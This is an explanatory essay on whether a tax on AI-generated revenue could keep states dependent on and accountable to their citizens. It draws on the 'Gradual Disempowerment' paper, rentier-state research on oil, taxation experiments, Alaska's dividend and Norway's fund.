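# Taxing AI-generated revenue: can it keep states dependent on their citizens?

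## What did the "Gradual Disempowerment" paper propose, and why is the tax linked to accountability?

A tax on AI-generated revenue is a proposed levy on the income that companies earn by selling AI services or by using AI in place of human workers. The usual argument for it is that governments raise much of their money from wages and from what wage-earners spend, and both would shrink if machines took over most of the work. The proposal also appears in writing about how people might lose control of their own societies as AI spreads, where the concern is political power more than the budget.

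In January 2025, six researchers, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, published the paper "Gradual Disempowerment". They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover, because AI would replace them, one function after another, in institutions that currently cannot run without them. One possible remedy they list is a progressive tax on AI-generated revenues, with a rate that rises with the amount of revenue. Other people often describe such a tax as a way to keep governments answerable to their citizens, but the researchers do not. They warn in the executive summary that states living mainly on taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent their citizens.

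### Why states need their citizens

Elections give governments an obvious reason to take notice of their people, but Kulveit and his co-authors think a less visible reason accounts for much of that attention. The short version of their paper appeared in July 2025 in the proceedings of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. In its abstract, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, from an implicit alignment that arises because large institutions rely on human participation to function. "Alignment" here means only that what an institution does roughly matches what people want.

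A state relies on its citizens for tax revenue, for its police and army, and for the daily work of running the law. Take the money first. A government that lives on taxes from wages needs a population healthy and skilled enough to earn, and willing enough to pay without a collector at every door. It loses revenue if it ruins people or drives them abroad. AI weakens this constraint by shrinking the part of national income that pays for human work. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing the use of AI models, reproduce a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from labour, as a share of GDP:

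$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and ε is an elasticity that measures how much taxable income from work shrinks in response to the tax. If ε is 1, a value chosen only for illustration, and the capital share rises from 40% to 90%, the most that any tax rate can raise from wages falls from 37.5% of GDP to about 9%.

The police and the army constrain a government because their members can refuse orders. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, gave an example in an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. If somebody claims on the radio today to be the new president, anyone who knows a few soldiers can call them to check, and the plotter still has to win over commanders who may not agree. Control of an automated army would depend on who has administrator access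 to the machines, and a handful of people might decide that. The law constrains a government in much the same way, because officials, clerks and judges can object, delay, leak or resign. A government that runs its administration on AI does not have to bargain with them.

Once AI can do all of this, elections may well continue. According to the paper, they would carry less weight, because citizens would have nothing besides their votes to withhold that the state would miss. Duvenaud gives another reason in the highlights Wiblin published from their interview. He expects politicians of every party to promise that AI will not take people's jobs and then to find that they have no workable way to slow automation, since a country that holds back falls behind its rivals. He worries less about one bad party entrenching itself than about competition pushing any party in office the same way.

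This argument rests on a claim about history. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated people well for two or three hundred years because freedom, private property and self-determination were the best recipe for growth: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." This is a conjecture, and he calls himself an amateur in the disciplines needed to test it. It already fits some groups poorly. Retired people, for example, do little paid work and do not serve in the army, yet elected governments court them. That may be because they live among workers whom the state does need and who expect to grow old themselves. But while most adults both vote and are useful to the state, it is hard to tell how much each protects them.

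Another objection is that people might resist as they became less useful. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that they show society sliding into catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". This criticism has some force against the argument about states. Citizens who can see that they are losing leverage have good reason to strike, vote and protest while they still have it, and earlier technologies did provoke organised resistance.

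Duvenaud expects opposition but thinks it would backfire. If 30% or 40% of people had no job and a great deal of free time, he says in Wiblin's highlights, a state could not survive the disruption it tolerates today, and it would no longer need to let people move freely to get to work. It would therefore restrict them. Both stories are plausible, and they differ largely in whether people resist while a general strike can still do damage.

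### The rentier state as a precedent

A rentier state lives largely on rent rather than on taxing its own people. Economists define rent as income above what it takes to keep a resource in use. Most of the income from cheaply pumped oil is rent, because the oil sells for far more than it costs to extract, and the classic rentier state sells such oil abroad. "Gradual Disempowerment" cites the standard reference on the subject, Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani's *The Rentier State* (1987). The paper uses these states as existing examples of governments that have less need of their citizens and therefore less reason to give them a say. It then applies the idea to AI, arguing that if taxable income moves from people's work to AI systems and their owners, the state's source of revenue moves too.

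Some versions of the comparison with rentier states focus on poverty, but the theory is about accountability. Irwin and colleagues name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and write that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. A government with plenty of rent can afford to be generous, so its people may live comfortably and still have no way to make it do anything.

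A hypothetical budget shows how the argument would apply to an AI tax. Suppose a government raises 100 a year, with 80 coming from wages and household spending and 20 from other sources. A strike that halves the 80 costs the government 40, which no government can ignore. If automation then cuts the 80 to 20 and a new tax on AI revenue supplies the missing 60, the government still raises 100, but a strike that halves what households pay costs it only 10.

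Without the AI tax, the strike would also have cost the government only 10, so automation destroys the citizens' fiscal leverage with or without the tax. But the tax changes the government's incentives afterwards. A government that has just lost 60 out of 100 has a pressing reason to slow automation or to keep people in work that it can tax. If the AI tax replaces the 60, the government no longer has that reason. This part of the executive summary's warning applies even to a tax that works as its designers hope.

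### What the authors proposed

The proposal is one bullet in section 6.3 of the paper, in a list of ways to stop AI from gaining too much influence. The tax is meant to redistribute resources to humans and subsidise human participation in key sectors. The proposal doesn't specify a rate, a collecting body, or a tax base, which is what the government would tax. The missing tax base matters because a tax on revenue falls on everything a company takes in, even if the company is losing money, while a tax on profit, which the executive summary discusses, falls only on what is left after costs. If the rate rises with revenue, a firm can also lower its tax bill by splitting in two, unless the law treats the two parts as one firm.

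Kulveit and his co-authors acknowledge that such restrictions sacrifice value that AI would otherwise have created, invite circumvention, need international coordination, and are mostly stopgaps. The more value a restriction sacrifices, the more a company gains by evading it and a country gains by declining to impose it, which makes coordination both necessary and hard to sustain. They write in the executive summary that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, and they make no exception for their own proposals. In the abstract of the ICML version, they call for technical research and governance approaches in general terms and do not mention taxation.

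Other people have read the aim of keeping the government fiscally accountable into the paper's bullet on taxation, but readers who stay close to the paper do not find it there. For example, 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile of the problem for people choosing careers, lists progressive taxation under "Preventing excessive AI influence", next to rules that require human oversight and cultural norms that support human agency. It lists more robust democratic processes under a different heading, "Strengthening human control".

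The heading suggests a political use for the tax, though not the popular one. Kulveit and his co-authors worry that companies which profit from replacing people will spend some of the profit on shaping policy and public opinion. A tax would leave them less to spend. This would limit AI companies' power over the state without directly increasing citizens' own.

Irwin and colleagues come closest to making the link explicit. They propose a charge on the use of AI models as a remedy for several economic risks, including gradual disempowerment. Yet they also accept the rentier argument that states drawing most of their revenue from AI capital will lose their incentive to look after citizens. They therefore want legislatures to pass the tax early, while governments still have some incentive to do so. This is a reasonable argument about timing, and it explains why a government that still needs its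 people might adopt the tax. It leaves open why the same government would keep listening to them ten years later, when its money comes from somewhere else.

### Shifted burdens

In section 5.2, Kulveit and his co-authors raise an objection to solving the problem with public money. They discuss "shifted burdens", where people use one institution to make up for the failure of another. If the economy no longer provides people with an income, the state can redistribute money to them. But that weakens the tie between taxation and representation, because the people who receive the money are no longer the people who supply it. It also gives the state economic leverage over them, since people who live on a public stipend can't switch payers the way workers can change employers, and the state that pays them also makes the law.

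Duvenaud has since discussed this mostly in terms of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. He told 80,000 Hours that a good outcome probably involves well-designed mechanisms to ensure that humans always receive some of the surplus, but he argues that such schemes are more fragile than they look. If a stipend is people's only income, they can get ahead only by persuading the government to give their group more of it, and politics becomes a full-time occupation with very high stakes.

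In Wiblin's highlights of the interview, Duvenaud compares the recipients to baby birds cheeping for food, since whatever one gets is unavailable to the others. He thinks this would also erode tolerance, because the government would have to decide whose way of life deserved support, and each group would have a motive to disparage the others. He concedes that people could instead campaign together for a larger payment to everyone. An equal payment fixed in law would remove much of the competition, though someone would still have to decide who was eligible. The host suggested that a guaranteed income would probably have to come with limits on how many children people could have, since each child would be a cost to everyone else, and Duvenaud agreed that unrestricted reproduction would be unstable in the long run. Making such decisions would give the state a great deal of leverage over the people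 who depend on it.

### Three separate claims

People who favour the tax tend to make three claims for it at once, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One claim, the first purpose in the bullet, is that the tax supports incomes. If AI companies earn enough and the government manages to collect the tax, the revenue could easily fund this support, but the support may not last. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that redistribution would matter more as wages disappeared, but that we should expect it to weaken if people's control over the government weakened. Goodwill or habit can sustain a stipend for a few years, but for it to last several decades, somebody has to be able to make the government pay it, so the claim about incomes also depends on accountability.

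Another is that the tax keeps people in work by covering the difference between what a person costs and what a machine costs. It might, but these jobs would not restore the state's old dependence on workers' taxes. If the government contributes 60 towards a wage of 100 and collects 30 in income tax, it loses 30 and would save money if the job ended.

"Gradual Disempowerment" does not claim that the tax would keep the state dependent on its citizens, and both the executive summary and the passage on shifted burdens count against that claim. The bullet's mention of human participation in key sectors suggests one way it could, though the paper does not name the sectors. If the subsidy kept human soldiers, police officers, judges and tax officials in their posts, the state would still need the cooperation of many of its citizens, wherever its money came from. That dependence would come from their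 work rather than their taxes, and it would last only as long as the government could not stop the subsidy and switch to machines.

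## Do states that live on rents answer less to their citizens, and is AI revenue such a rent?

The evidence behind the warning about AI-funded states comes from states that depend on oil revenue. Political scientists have studied those states for more than fifty years and still disagree about whether oil harms democracy and, if so, how.

### How rent might weaken accountability

In a 1970 essay on Iran, the economist Hossein Mahdavy defined rentier states as those whose governments receive large payments directly from foreigners. *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner's survey of this literature, recounts that Mahdavy wrote mostly about industrial development. He mentioned only at the end that a government with oil money can grow without taxing its citizens, which leaves it free to bribe some opponents and coerce others. Beblawi, Luciani and others built a theory on this remark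 in the 1980s and gave it the slogan "no representation without taxation".

The theory has several parts, and some could be true without the others. People who pay no tax may take less interest in what the government spends. A government with money to spare can buy loyalty with public jobs, subsidies and patronage, and pay soldiers and police well enough to keep them on its side when protests start. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross added that countries tend to become more democratic as they get richer, but that wealth from oil seems to lack this effect. A government that kept taxing households alongside AI companies might keep its citizens interested in how it spends. But taxing households would not prevent patronage or repression, which require only that the government has plenty of money it can spend as it likes.

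Scholars have predicted both that rulers with oil money will spoil their people and that they will neglect them, and there are clear cases of each. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource rents, a little over $8,000 per person, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared the two countries and think that rulers share the money when they fear a revolt. If so, fear of unrest can partly replace dependence on taxes as a reason to provide for citizens, but a government with automated police would have less to fear.

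### Does oil make states less democratic?

Ross (2001) studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found lower democracy scores where fuel exports made up more of the economy. But countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, which weakens such comparisons. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) therefore compared each country with itself over time, using some data that go back to 1800. If oil harms democracy, a country should become less democratic as it relies more on oil. They found no such pattern, and the results from many of their models suggested that oil helps democracy.

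Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They object that Haber and Menaldo's country histories have no control group. Oil states became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil moved much further toward democracy. Most of the two centuries of data also contain no information about oil's effect. Before 1918 no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person (in 2007 dollars), and in 1949 only four produced that much.

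Andersen and Ross therefore let the effect of oil change partway through. Without its control variables and some terms for short-run changes, their model is

$$\Delta D_t = \beta_1 O_{t-1} + \beta_2\,(O_{t-1} \times P_t)$$

where D is a country's democracy score from 0 to 100, O is its oil income per person, and P is 0 up to 1980 and 1 afterwards. The effect of oil is β₁ before the break and β₁ + β₂ after it. They find that β₂ is negative, and that the sum is clearly negative too if the break comes in 1982 or later. A simple count agrees with this. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate, but after 1980 the others did so more than twice as often.

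Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies kept most of the rent from oil outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced new contracts on the companies. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. They admit they cannot prove this caused the change, because the data on nationalisation are too poor. If they are right, oil did little political damage until states took the rent from private companies. That matters for AI because a heavy tax on its revenue would also move money from companies to states.

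The estimated effect is modest. In a related model with the break at 1980, a rise in oil income of one standard deviation, or $2,618 per person, lowers the democracy score by about one point on a 100-point scale over five years. With the break at 1984, the drop is 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross regard such figures as underestimates because the models average over autocracies and democracies. They read other studies as showing that oil keeps autocracies in place but has no average effect on democracies.

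Smith and Waldner are more sceptical. They think any curse is found overwhelmingly in the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even there much of it comes from survivorship bias. They argue that a small sheikhdom without oil would probably have been absorbed by a larger neighbour, and so would not appear in any dataset. Once they correct for this, they find no evidence of a curse. They also point to Indonesia and Mexico, major oil producers that became democracies around the end of the last century, and to Venezuela, where oil money arguably paid for decades of democracy.

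This objection applies less to studies of countries whose oil production has declined, because these compare each country before and after its peak. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) covers 36 countries that had at least ten years of falling production. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. That count overstates the support for the theory, since much of the world democratised in the same period. Relative to the general trend among these oil producers, democracy scores rose by about 9 points on a 100-point scale over 15 years, and by about 13 in countries that peaked after 1980. For earlier peaks the rise was smaller and could be due to chance, which is consistent with the date in the 2014 paper.

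Government revenue fell after the peak, while protests increased and elections became more competitive. Another event around the time of the peaks might explain these changes, though the three think this unlikely. On balance, the evidence favours a real effect, mostly in autocracies and mostly after governments took the rent. It also suggests that people regain some influence when the money runs out, but there is no obvious reason why AI revenue would run out.

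### What taxation does to individuals

Country comparisons cannot show whether untaxed people actually demand less. Several researchers have tested this directly, with results that at first look contradictory.

*On Revenues and Accountability* (de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 6,839 citizens in Ghana and Uganda. Interviewers told each person that a large sum of money was coming, and randomly described it as taxes, oil revenue, foreign aid to the government, or foreign aid to non-governmental organisations. They then invited people to sign a petition for an independent agency to track the money, text their member of parliament, and give part of their interview fee to watchdog groups. More than half signed and about half donated. Whether the government's money came from taxes, oil or aid made no difference to how people responded. About 500 current and former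 members of parliament also saw no difference between the sources. The team published the result in a journal as *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes* (2019).

*Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability* (Martin 2016) reports games played for real money in Kampala, Uganda, with 296 people as citizens. In the tax version, the citizen received 1,000 shillings and lost 500 in tax, which the experimenters doubled and gave to a "leader". In the grant version, the citizen received 500 and the leader got 1,000 from outside. Either way, the citizen held 500 and the leader 1,000 when the leader decided how much to give the citizen. The citizen could then pay 100 shillings to have 400 taken from the leader. On average, untaxed citizens punished leaders who gave less than 408 shillings, while taxed citizens punished those who gave less than 460, a threshold 12% to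 13% higher. Among the people with the most experience of paying tax, the threshold was 30% higher in the tax version.

Martin attributes this to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain. In the model, a citizen punishes the leader when

$$\beta\,\Delta u > c$$

Here Δu is the satisfaction the citizen loses because the leader kept money, β is how much the citizen cares about punishing bad leaders, and c is the cost of punishing them. A taxed citizen already has less than they earned, so each shilling the leader keeps hurts them more than it would hurt an untaxed citizen, which makes Δu larger. This holds even if the citizen can't refuse the tax.

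The results from Indonesia are weaker. Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, worked with 1,863 people in an oil-rich district of Java. Some paid a simulated tax and heard how much of the district's budget came from taxes, while the others heard how much came from windfalls. The tax made people about five percentage points more likely to be willing to monitor the budget and about six points more likely to use a postcard to signal dissatisfaction with the incumbent, but it did not raise political participation in general. When Paler gave people information about actual spending, the windfall group cared just as much about misused money as the tax group.

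Only Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), studied a real tax. In 2016 a provincial government in the Democratic Republic of Congo sent collectors door to door in a random selection of the 356 neighbourhoods of Kananga, a city where almost nobody had paid property tax. Compliance rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were about five percentage points, or 31%, more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, although taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income. People who had paid the tax were no more likely to take part than those who had not. Many speakers at the meetings treated payment as something to bargain with. One complained that the government did nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" Weigel thinks bargaining explains the results best, though it cannot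 explain why people who had already paid also took part.

These studies probably disagree mostly because they gave people different experiences. De la Cuesta and colleagues' interviewees heard a sentence about taxes, so they had no fresh loss to resent and no payment to withhold. Martin's players lost money they had earned, and the residents of Kananga had a bill they could refuse to pay. De la Cuesta's team also suggests that Ghanaians and Ugandans feel they own the oil and aid money, and that value-added tax hides how much they pay. People seem to care about public money wherever it comes from, and to be somewhat readier to act when they are taxed directly.

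The findings from Kananga may not apply to a rich country with an AI tax. The campaign there was the first of its kind, and ICTD, a research centre on taxation in developing countries, cautions that the effect may fade as people get used to paying. Automation would also do the reverse of what Weigel studied, because people who had paid income tax all their lives would stop. The nearest case is Uganda's abolition in 2006 of a tax on all adult men. Martin reports a common view among local observers that citizens engaged less with the government afterwards, but nobody measured this.

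### How far AI resembles oil

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made the fullest case for the analogy in 2025, under the name "the intelligence curse". They describe the state's incentives much as "Gradual Disempowerment" does, but take the comparison with oil further. They argue that AI is more like oil than the plough or the steam engine, because it takes immense capital and a few organisations will control it. They propose government budgets as a warning sign. Company taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's public revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They expect the intelligence curse to be worse than the oil curse, because oil states still need people to staff the army and the ministries, and their rulers have a reason to develop other industries in case the oil runs out.

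Some critics reject the evidence from oil, arguing that well-governed Norway and impoverished Congo differ in too many ways for the contrast to prove anything. Others think the mechanism is too slow, since a coup, propaganda or corporate lobbying could take power from people long before fiscal incentives had much effect. Drago and Laine answer that coups and lobbying become easier once people have lost their economic role. That is a fair reply, but it implies that tax revenue is only one protection among several.

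AI revenue may not be a rent. Mahdavy's definition requires payments from foreigners directly to the treasury, which excludes a tax on services sold at home. AI companies also have to keep buying chips and electricity, and if they compete hard, much of the gain will go to their customers through lower prices. Rent will arise where something stays scarce, such as computing power or the few best models. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* treats such income as a rent that governments should claim early, through royalties or public shareholdings, and cites the state funds of Norway, Singapore and Abu Dhabi. Abu Dhabi is a monarchy, so a state can evidently capture and invest a rent well without answering to voters.

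Most oil-exporting states own their oil, while private companies own the leading AI systems. An ordinary company tax would leave those companies' owners most of the profit, an arrangement closer to the oil industry of the early 1960s than to that of 1974. But AI profits might grow so large that even a modest share would pay for the whole government. Private ownership also doesn't fully protect accountability. Smith and Waldner describe research by Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe on American states where private companies held the oil and coal. The more rent a state had, the less it taxed and the less competitive its elections for governor were. The states remained democracies, so the harm was far milder than in an oil monarchy.

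Oil fields stay where they are, whereas a company can run an AI model in another country. This may matter less if the tax falls on sales to local customers. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a British levy on AI revenue raises the same amount whether the data centres are in London or Oregon. Companies in the simulation respond by supplying less AI, which cuts output to about 78% of its untaxed level and lowers tax revenue by 5% to 25%. Tax revenue still rises with the tax rate, but because the model caps the harm the tax can do in each period, the simulation can't show whether revenue would fall above some rate. Such a levy makes the state depend on the AI companies' local customers. If those customers are people spending their wages, the state still needs them to earn, but it doesn't if automated companies mostly sell to one another.

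An oil industry employs few people and can hire many of them abroad. AI companies, for now, need skilled engineers, a reliable power grid and courts that enforce contracts. The state needs tax officials who can distinguish revenue earned from AI used at home from both royalties and income that companies book through related firms. A government living on AI revenue would therefore have reasons to maintain institutions that an oil monarchy can neglect, and citizens might benefit from some of them. But it would maintain them for the companies, and AI may eventually replace the engineers and the officials.

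The most reassuring difference is that many of the countries that would tax AI are already democracies, as Norway was when it found oil. If Andersen and Ross are right that oil has no average effect on democracies, these countries have much less to fear. New democracies may be more vulnerable. Nathan Jensen and Leonard Wantchekon, whose work Smith and Waldner summarise, found that African countries with more resource wealth were more likely to slide back from democracy between 1994 and 1998. In every oil-rich democracy so far, most adults could still work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Nobody has observed a democracy that no longer needed its citizens for any of these, so the record of established democracies may be a poor guide to how AI revenue would affect them.

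### Taxpayers who can bargain

The idea that taxation brings representation depends on bargaining. In 1985 Robert Bates and Donald Lien argued that a government seeking revenue may defer to taxpayers' wishes so that they pay more willingly. Bates and Lien add, in a passage that de la Cuesta and colleagues quote, that taxpayers may get better terms "the more mobile the assets the citizens hold". For example, a merchant who can ship goods abroad may get a better deal than a farmer who cannot move the land.

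Unlike an oil well, an AI company can bargain with the government. It can threaten to build its next data centre elsewhere, or to withdraw a service that half the ministries use. On Bates and Lien's reasoning, a government that lived on AI taxes would still answer to its taxpayers, but those taxpayers would be a handful of companies. In the hypothetical budget of 100, AI taxes supply 60 and households supply 20. If five companies paid equal shares of the 60, the government could lose 12 when one of them left, more than the 10 it would lose if a tax strike halved what every household paid. The company's board could also decide to leave in an afternoon, while the strike would need millions of people to take part.

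The companies' bargaining power has limits. If a departing company's customers switched to a rival that stayed, the government would lose much less than 12. A company would also hesitate to give up a large market. Small countries and countries with a single dominant supplier would be in the weakest position.

The governments of oil-producing countries once faced companies like this. The international oil companies colluded to control world supplies and kept most of the rent, until the exporting countries also colluded, through OPEC, and seized the companies' assets. A government could try the same with AI by taking over the companies or a controlling share of them. It would no longer have to bargain with their owners, but it would then own the source of its revenue, as the oil states did by the mid-1970s, when, on Andersen and Ross's account, oil began to hinder democracy.

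## How would the money have to be raised and spent to keep the state dependent on citizens?

A government that taxes AI companies heavily, or takes them over, still has to decide what to do with the money. Some choices would make it more dependent on its citizens than others would. An invented economy makes these choices easier to compare. Its national income is 100, made up of 70 in AI profits, 15 in wages and 15 in other capital income, and the state needs 30. For simplicity, "citizens" here means people who own no capital and live on their wages.

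### Keeping the money in the treasury

The simplest arrangement puts the AI tax into the general budget. The state raises 21 from a 30% tax on AI profits, 6 from a 40% tax on wages and 3 from a 20% tax on other capital income. The tax on citizens' wages then supplies 20% of the budget, so the state has some financial reason to care whether people work and pay tax.

The government could easily cut that tie by raising the AI tax from 30% to about 39%, which would bring in another 6 and allow it to abolish the wage tax. Most voters would probably welcome the change.

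Governments may also spend money less carefully when they did not have to ask citizens for it. *Oil to Cash* (Moss, 2011), a proposal for poor countries about to start producing oil, cites surveys of how much public money goes missing. In Uganda in the 1990s, 87% of the non-wage education budget never reached the schools. The loss fell to 18% after the schools' allocations were posted on their doors. Publishing allocations costs much less than setting up a new tax system, but it only helps citizens complain about missing money and doesn't give them any revenue to withhold from the government.

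### Paying the money out and taxing it back

*Addressing the Natural Resource Curse* (Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian, 2013) proposed taking Nigeria's oil money away from its government and giving Nigerians a constitutional right to equal shares of it. Anyone who did not receive a share could sue. With the oil money gone, the government would have to tax people for whatever it needed, as governments without oil do. Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian concede that handing out money and collecting it again wastes administrative effort, but they think the change in the government's incentives justifies this. Moss made the same case for new oil producers, and added that people would watch the oil revenue more closely if their own income depended on it.

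In the invented economy, the government pays citizens the 21 it raised from the AI tax, which lifts their income from 15 to 36. It then taxes that income at 75% and collects 27.

| | Treasury keeps the AI tax | Citizens receive it and pay tax |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' income before tax | 15 | 36 |
| Tax from citizens | 6 | 27 |
| AI tax left in the treasury | 21 | 0 |
| Tax on other capital income | 3 | 3 |
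| State budget | 30 | 30 |
| Citizens' share of the budget | 20% | 90% |
| Final income of citizens | 9 | 9 |
| Final income of AI owners | 49 | 49 |
| Final income of other owners | 12 | 12 |

Citizens now supply 90% of the budget, but each group ends up with the same amount as before. A government that cancelled the dividend and went back to the 40% wage tax would lose nothing. If citizens refused to pay their taxes, the government would at first be short by 27, but it could stop the next dividend and keep the 21. Its net loss would be 6, the same as when the treasury keeps the money. So the state depends on its citizens here only because the law requires it and politicians would find the law hard to change, not for economic reasons.

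The example also favors the scheme by assuming that people work as much when they keep 25 of every 100 they earn as when they keep 60. To keep the tax on wages at 40%, a government would have to take back the entire dividend to reach its 30, or spend less. In the example, someone without a job would gain a quarter of the dividend, while people with good wages would lose because they would pay much more tax than before.

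Supporters can reply that a legal and political tie is still worth having. If citizens receive the money, the legislature has to vote openly either to tax them at 75% or to stop paying them, whereas if the treasury keeps it, the government can keep receiving it without asking anyone. Jay Hammond, the governor who championed Alaska's oil dividend, wanted something like this. Moss quotes his plan to give Alaskans shares of the oil money and let them decide which services they wanted enough "to permit government to recoup those shares in taxes".

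Visible taxes may also change how people behave, as Martin's games in Kampala suggest. But the effect there was modest, and it probably depends on people seeing the full payment arrive and then getting a tax bill. If the government deducted the tax first, people would see only a small benefit. Legal ownership could matter more if the courts enforce it and politicians comply.

### What politicians did to Alaska's dividend

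Alaska has carried out half of this plan. It pays out oil money but does not tax it back. Voters created the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976 to save some of the state's oil wealth, and since 1982 most residents have received a yearly dividend from its earnings. Supporters saw the dividend as a way to give residents a stake in the fund (Bohrer, 2025, *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund*). This seemed to work for a long time. In 2002, a researcher quoted by Moss wrote that most politicians considered it "political suicide" to suggest any change that might shrink the payment.

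In 2016, with the state short of money, the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend, and the legislature did not override him. One serving and two former legislators sued, according to Justia's summary of *Wielechowski v. Alaska*. In 2017 the state's supreme court upheld the cut as constitutional because the fund's income goes through the normal budget process, including the governor's veto, as the Alaska Department of Law noted at the time. The dividend formula is still law, but legislators can ignore it.

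They have done so ever since. In 2025 each resident got $1,000, though the formula would have given about $3,800. For 2026 the state's House of Representatives voted for $1,500, and records from the Alaska Legislative Finance Division show that a later version of the budget cut this to $1,000. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) gives the final figure as $1,200, including $200 to help with energy costs.

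The money withheld from residents pays for the government. Corinne Smith (2026), in *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*, reports that Alaska has no personal income tax or state sales tax. More than 60% of its general-purpose budget comes from the fund and roughly 30% from oil revenue. In *PFD cuts leave money on the table*, Keithley (2026), who campaigns against the cuts, puts the gap between the formula and the 2026 payment at $1.8 billion. He cites the economist Matthew Berman, who calls the cut a tax. That is right in economic terms, because withholding about $2,700 from every recipient is the same as paying the full dividend and then charging each of them $2,700. But Alaskans cannot refuse to pay this tax or earn less to avoid it, so they pay for much of their government without the bargaining power that taxpayers are supposed to have.

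They still have votes, and the Juneau Empire reports that since 2020 legislators have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years. The constitution also bars legislators from spending the fund's principal, though they can spend its earnings. The dividend was backed only by an ordinary law, which stopped binding anyone once the state was short of money. This is one case, but it supports Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian's view that the right to a share belongs in the constitution.

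### Paying for human work

"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes subsidising human jobs. The subsidised workers would pay income tax, but whether the state would need them as taxpayers depends on how cheap the machines are.

Suppose that a worker earns w and a machine could do the same job for m. An employer will keep the worker only if the government pays the difference, w − m. If the government taxes wages at a rate t, it comes out ahead when

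$$tw > w - m, \quad \text{or} \quad m > (1-t)w$$

With a 40% tax, the subsidy pays for itself only if the machine costs more than 60% of the wage. If a worker earns 10 and the machine costs 8, the government pays a subsidy of 2 and collects 4 in tax, so it has a financial reason to keep that person employed. If the machine's price falls to 1, the government pays 9 to collect 4. Savings on unemployment benefits would make the job worth subsidizing for somewhat longer, while lost tax on the machine owner's profit would shorten that time. Either way, the subsidy stops paying for itself as machines get cheaper, which is when workers most need protection.

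Budget figures could hide this. Suppose the state in the invented economy spends 10 on subsidies, which raise wages from 15 to 25. Wage tax then rises from 6 to 10, and citizens' share of total revenue from 20% to 29%. The state looks more dependent on them, but after paying for the subsidies it has only 24 left for everything else, 6 less than it needs.

A subsidy that loses money can still keep the state dependent on citizens' work if it goes to jobs, such as policing, where the government could not cope with a mass walkout. Those may be the hardest jobs to protect. Kulveit and his co-authors expect countries that rely on people for defence to fall behind countries that automate it, so the pressure to end the subsidy would be especially strong in the army.

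### Putting the money out of reach

Norway limits how much of its oil wealth the government can spend. The revenue goes into a fund that, according to the IMF, was worth about 490% of mainland GDP (the economy without oil and gas) in 2024. The government may spend around 3% of the fund's value a year, roughly what it expects the fund to earn after inflation. *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026*, part of the Norwegian Government's budget proposal, puts planned spending from the fund at 579.4 billion kroner, which is 2.8% of the fund and 26.8% of budget expenditure. Nearly three quarters of the budget has to come from elsewhere, so the government still needs people who work and pay tax.

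A spending rule lasts only if someone defends it. The World Bank lent money for Chad's oil pipeline on the condition that Chad set up a special fund and reserve 80% of the oil revenue for development and poverty reduction. Once the pipeline was finished, Chad repaid the loan, and its parliament repealed the law reserving the revenue so that the government could spend the money on other things, including the military. Moss thinks there was no political backlash because no influential group of Chadians had a stake in the fund. Norway's spending rule, by contrast, has broad support across parties.

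If the fund grows large enough, it could also weaken the state's dependence on its citizens. On the 2026 figures, withdrawing 3% a year would pay for the entire Norwegian state if the fund were about three and a half times as large relative to the budget. The government could then follow the 3% rule and still need no taxpayers.

Norway can put its oil money into a fund because the rest of its economy is large enough to tax. In the invented economy, most income comes from AI profits, so the state couldn't do the same. If it saved the 21 from the AI tax, it would have 9 left to cover spending of 30, and even if it confiscated every wage it would have only 18. A country could start saving earlier, while wages were still high, but then the fund might grow until it could finance the government alone.

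The state could also give citizens shares in the AI companies. If citizens owned 30% of the companies, the same 21 would reach them without passing through the budget. To take the money, the government would have to tax it or seize the shares, whereas Alaska's governor needed only a veto. Most legal systems protect private property better than a line in next year's budget, so this is probably the most durable way to organise a dividend.

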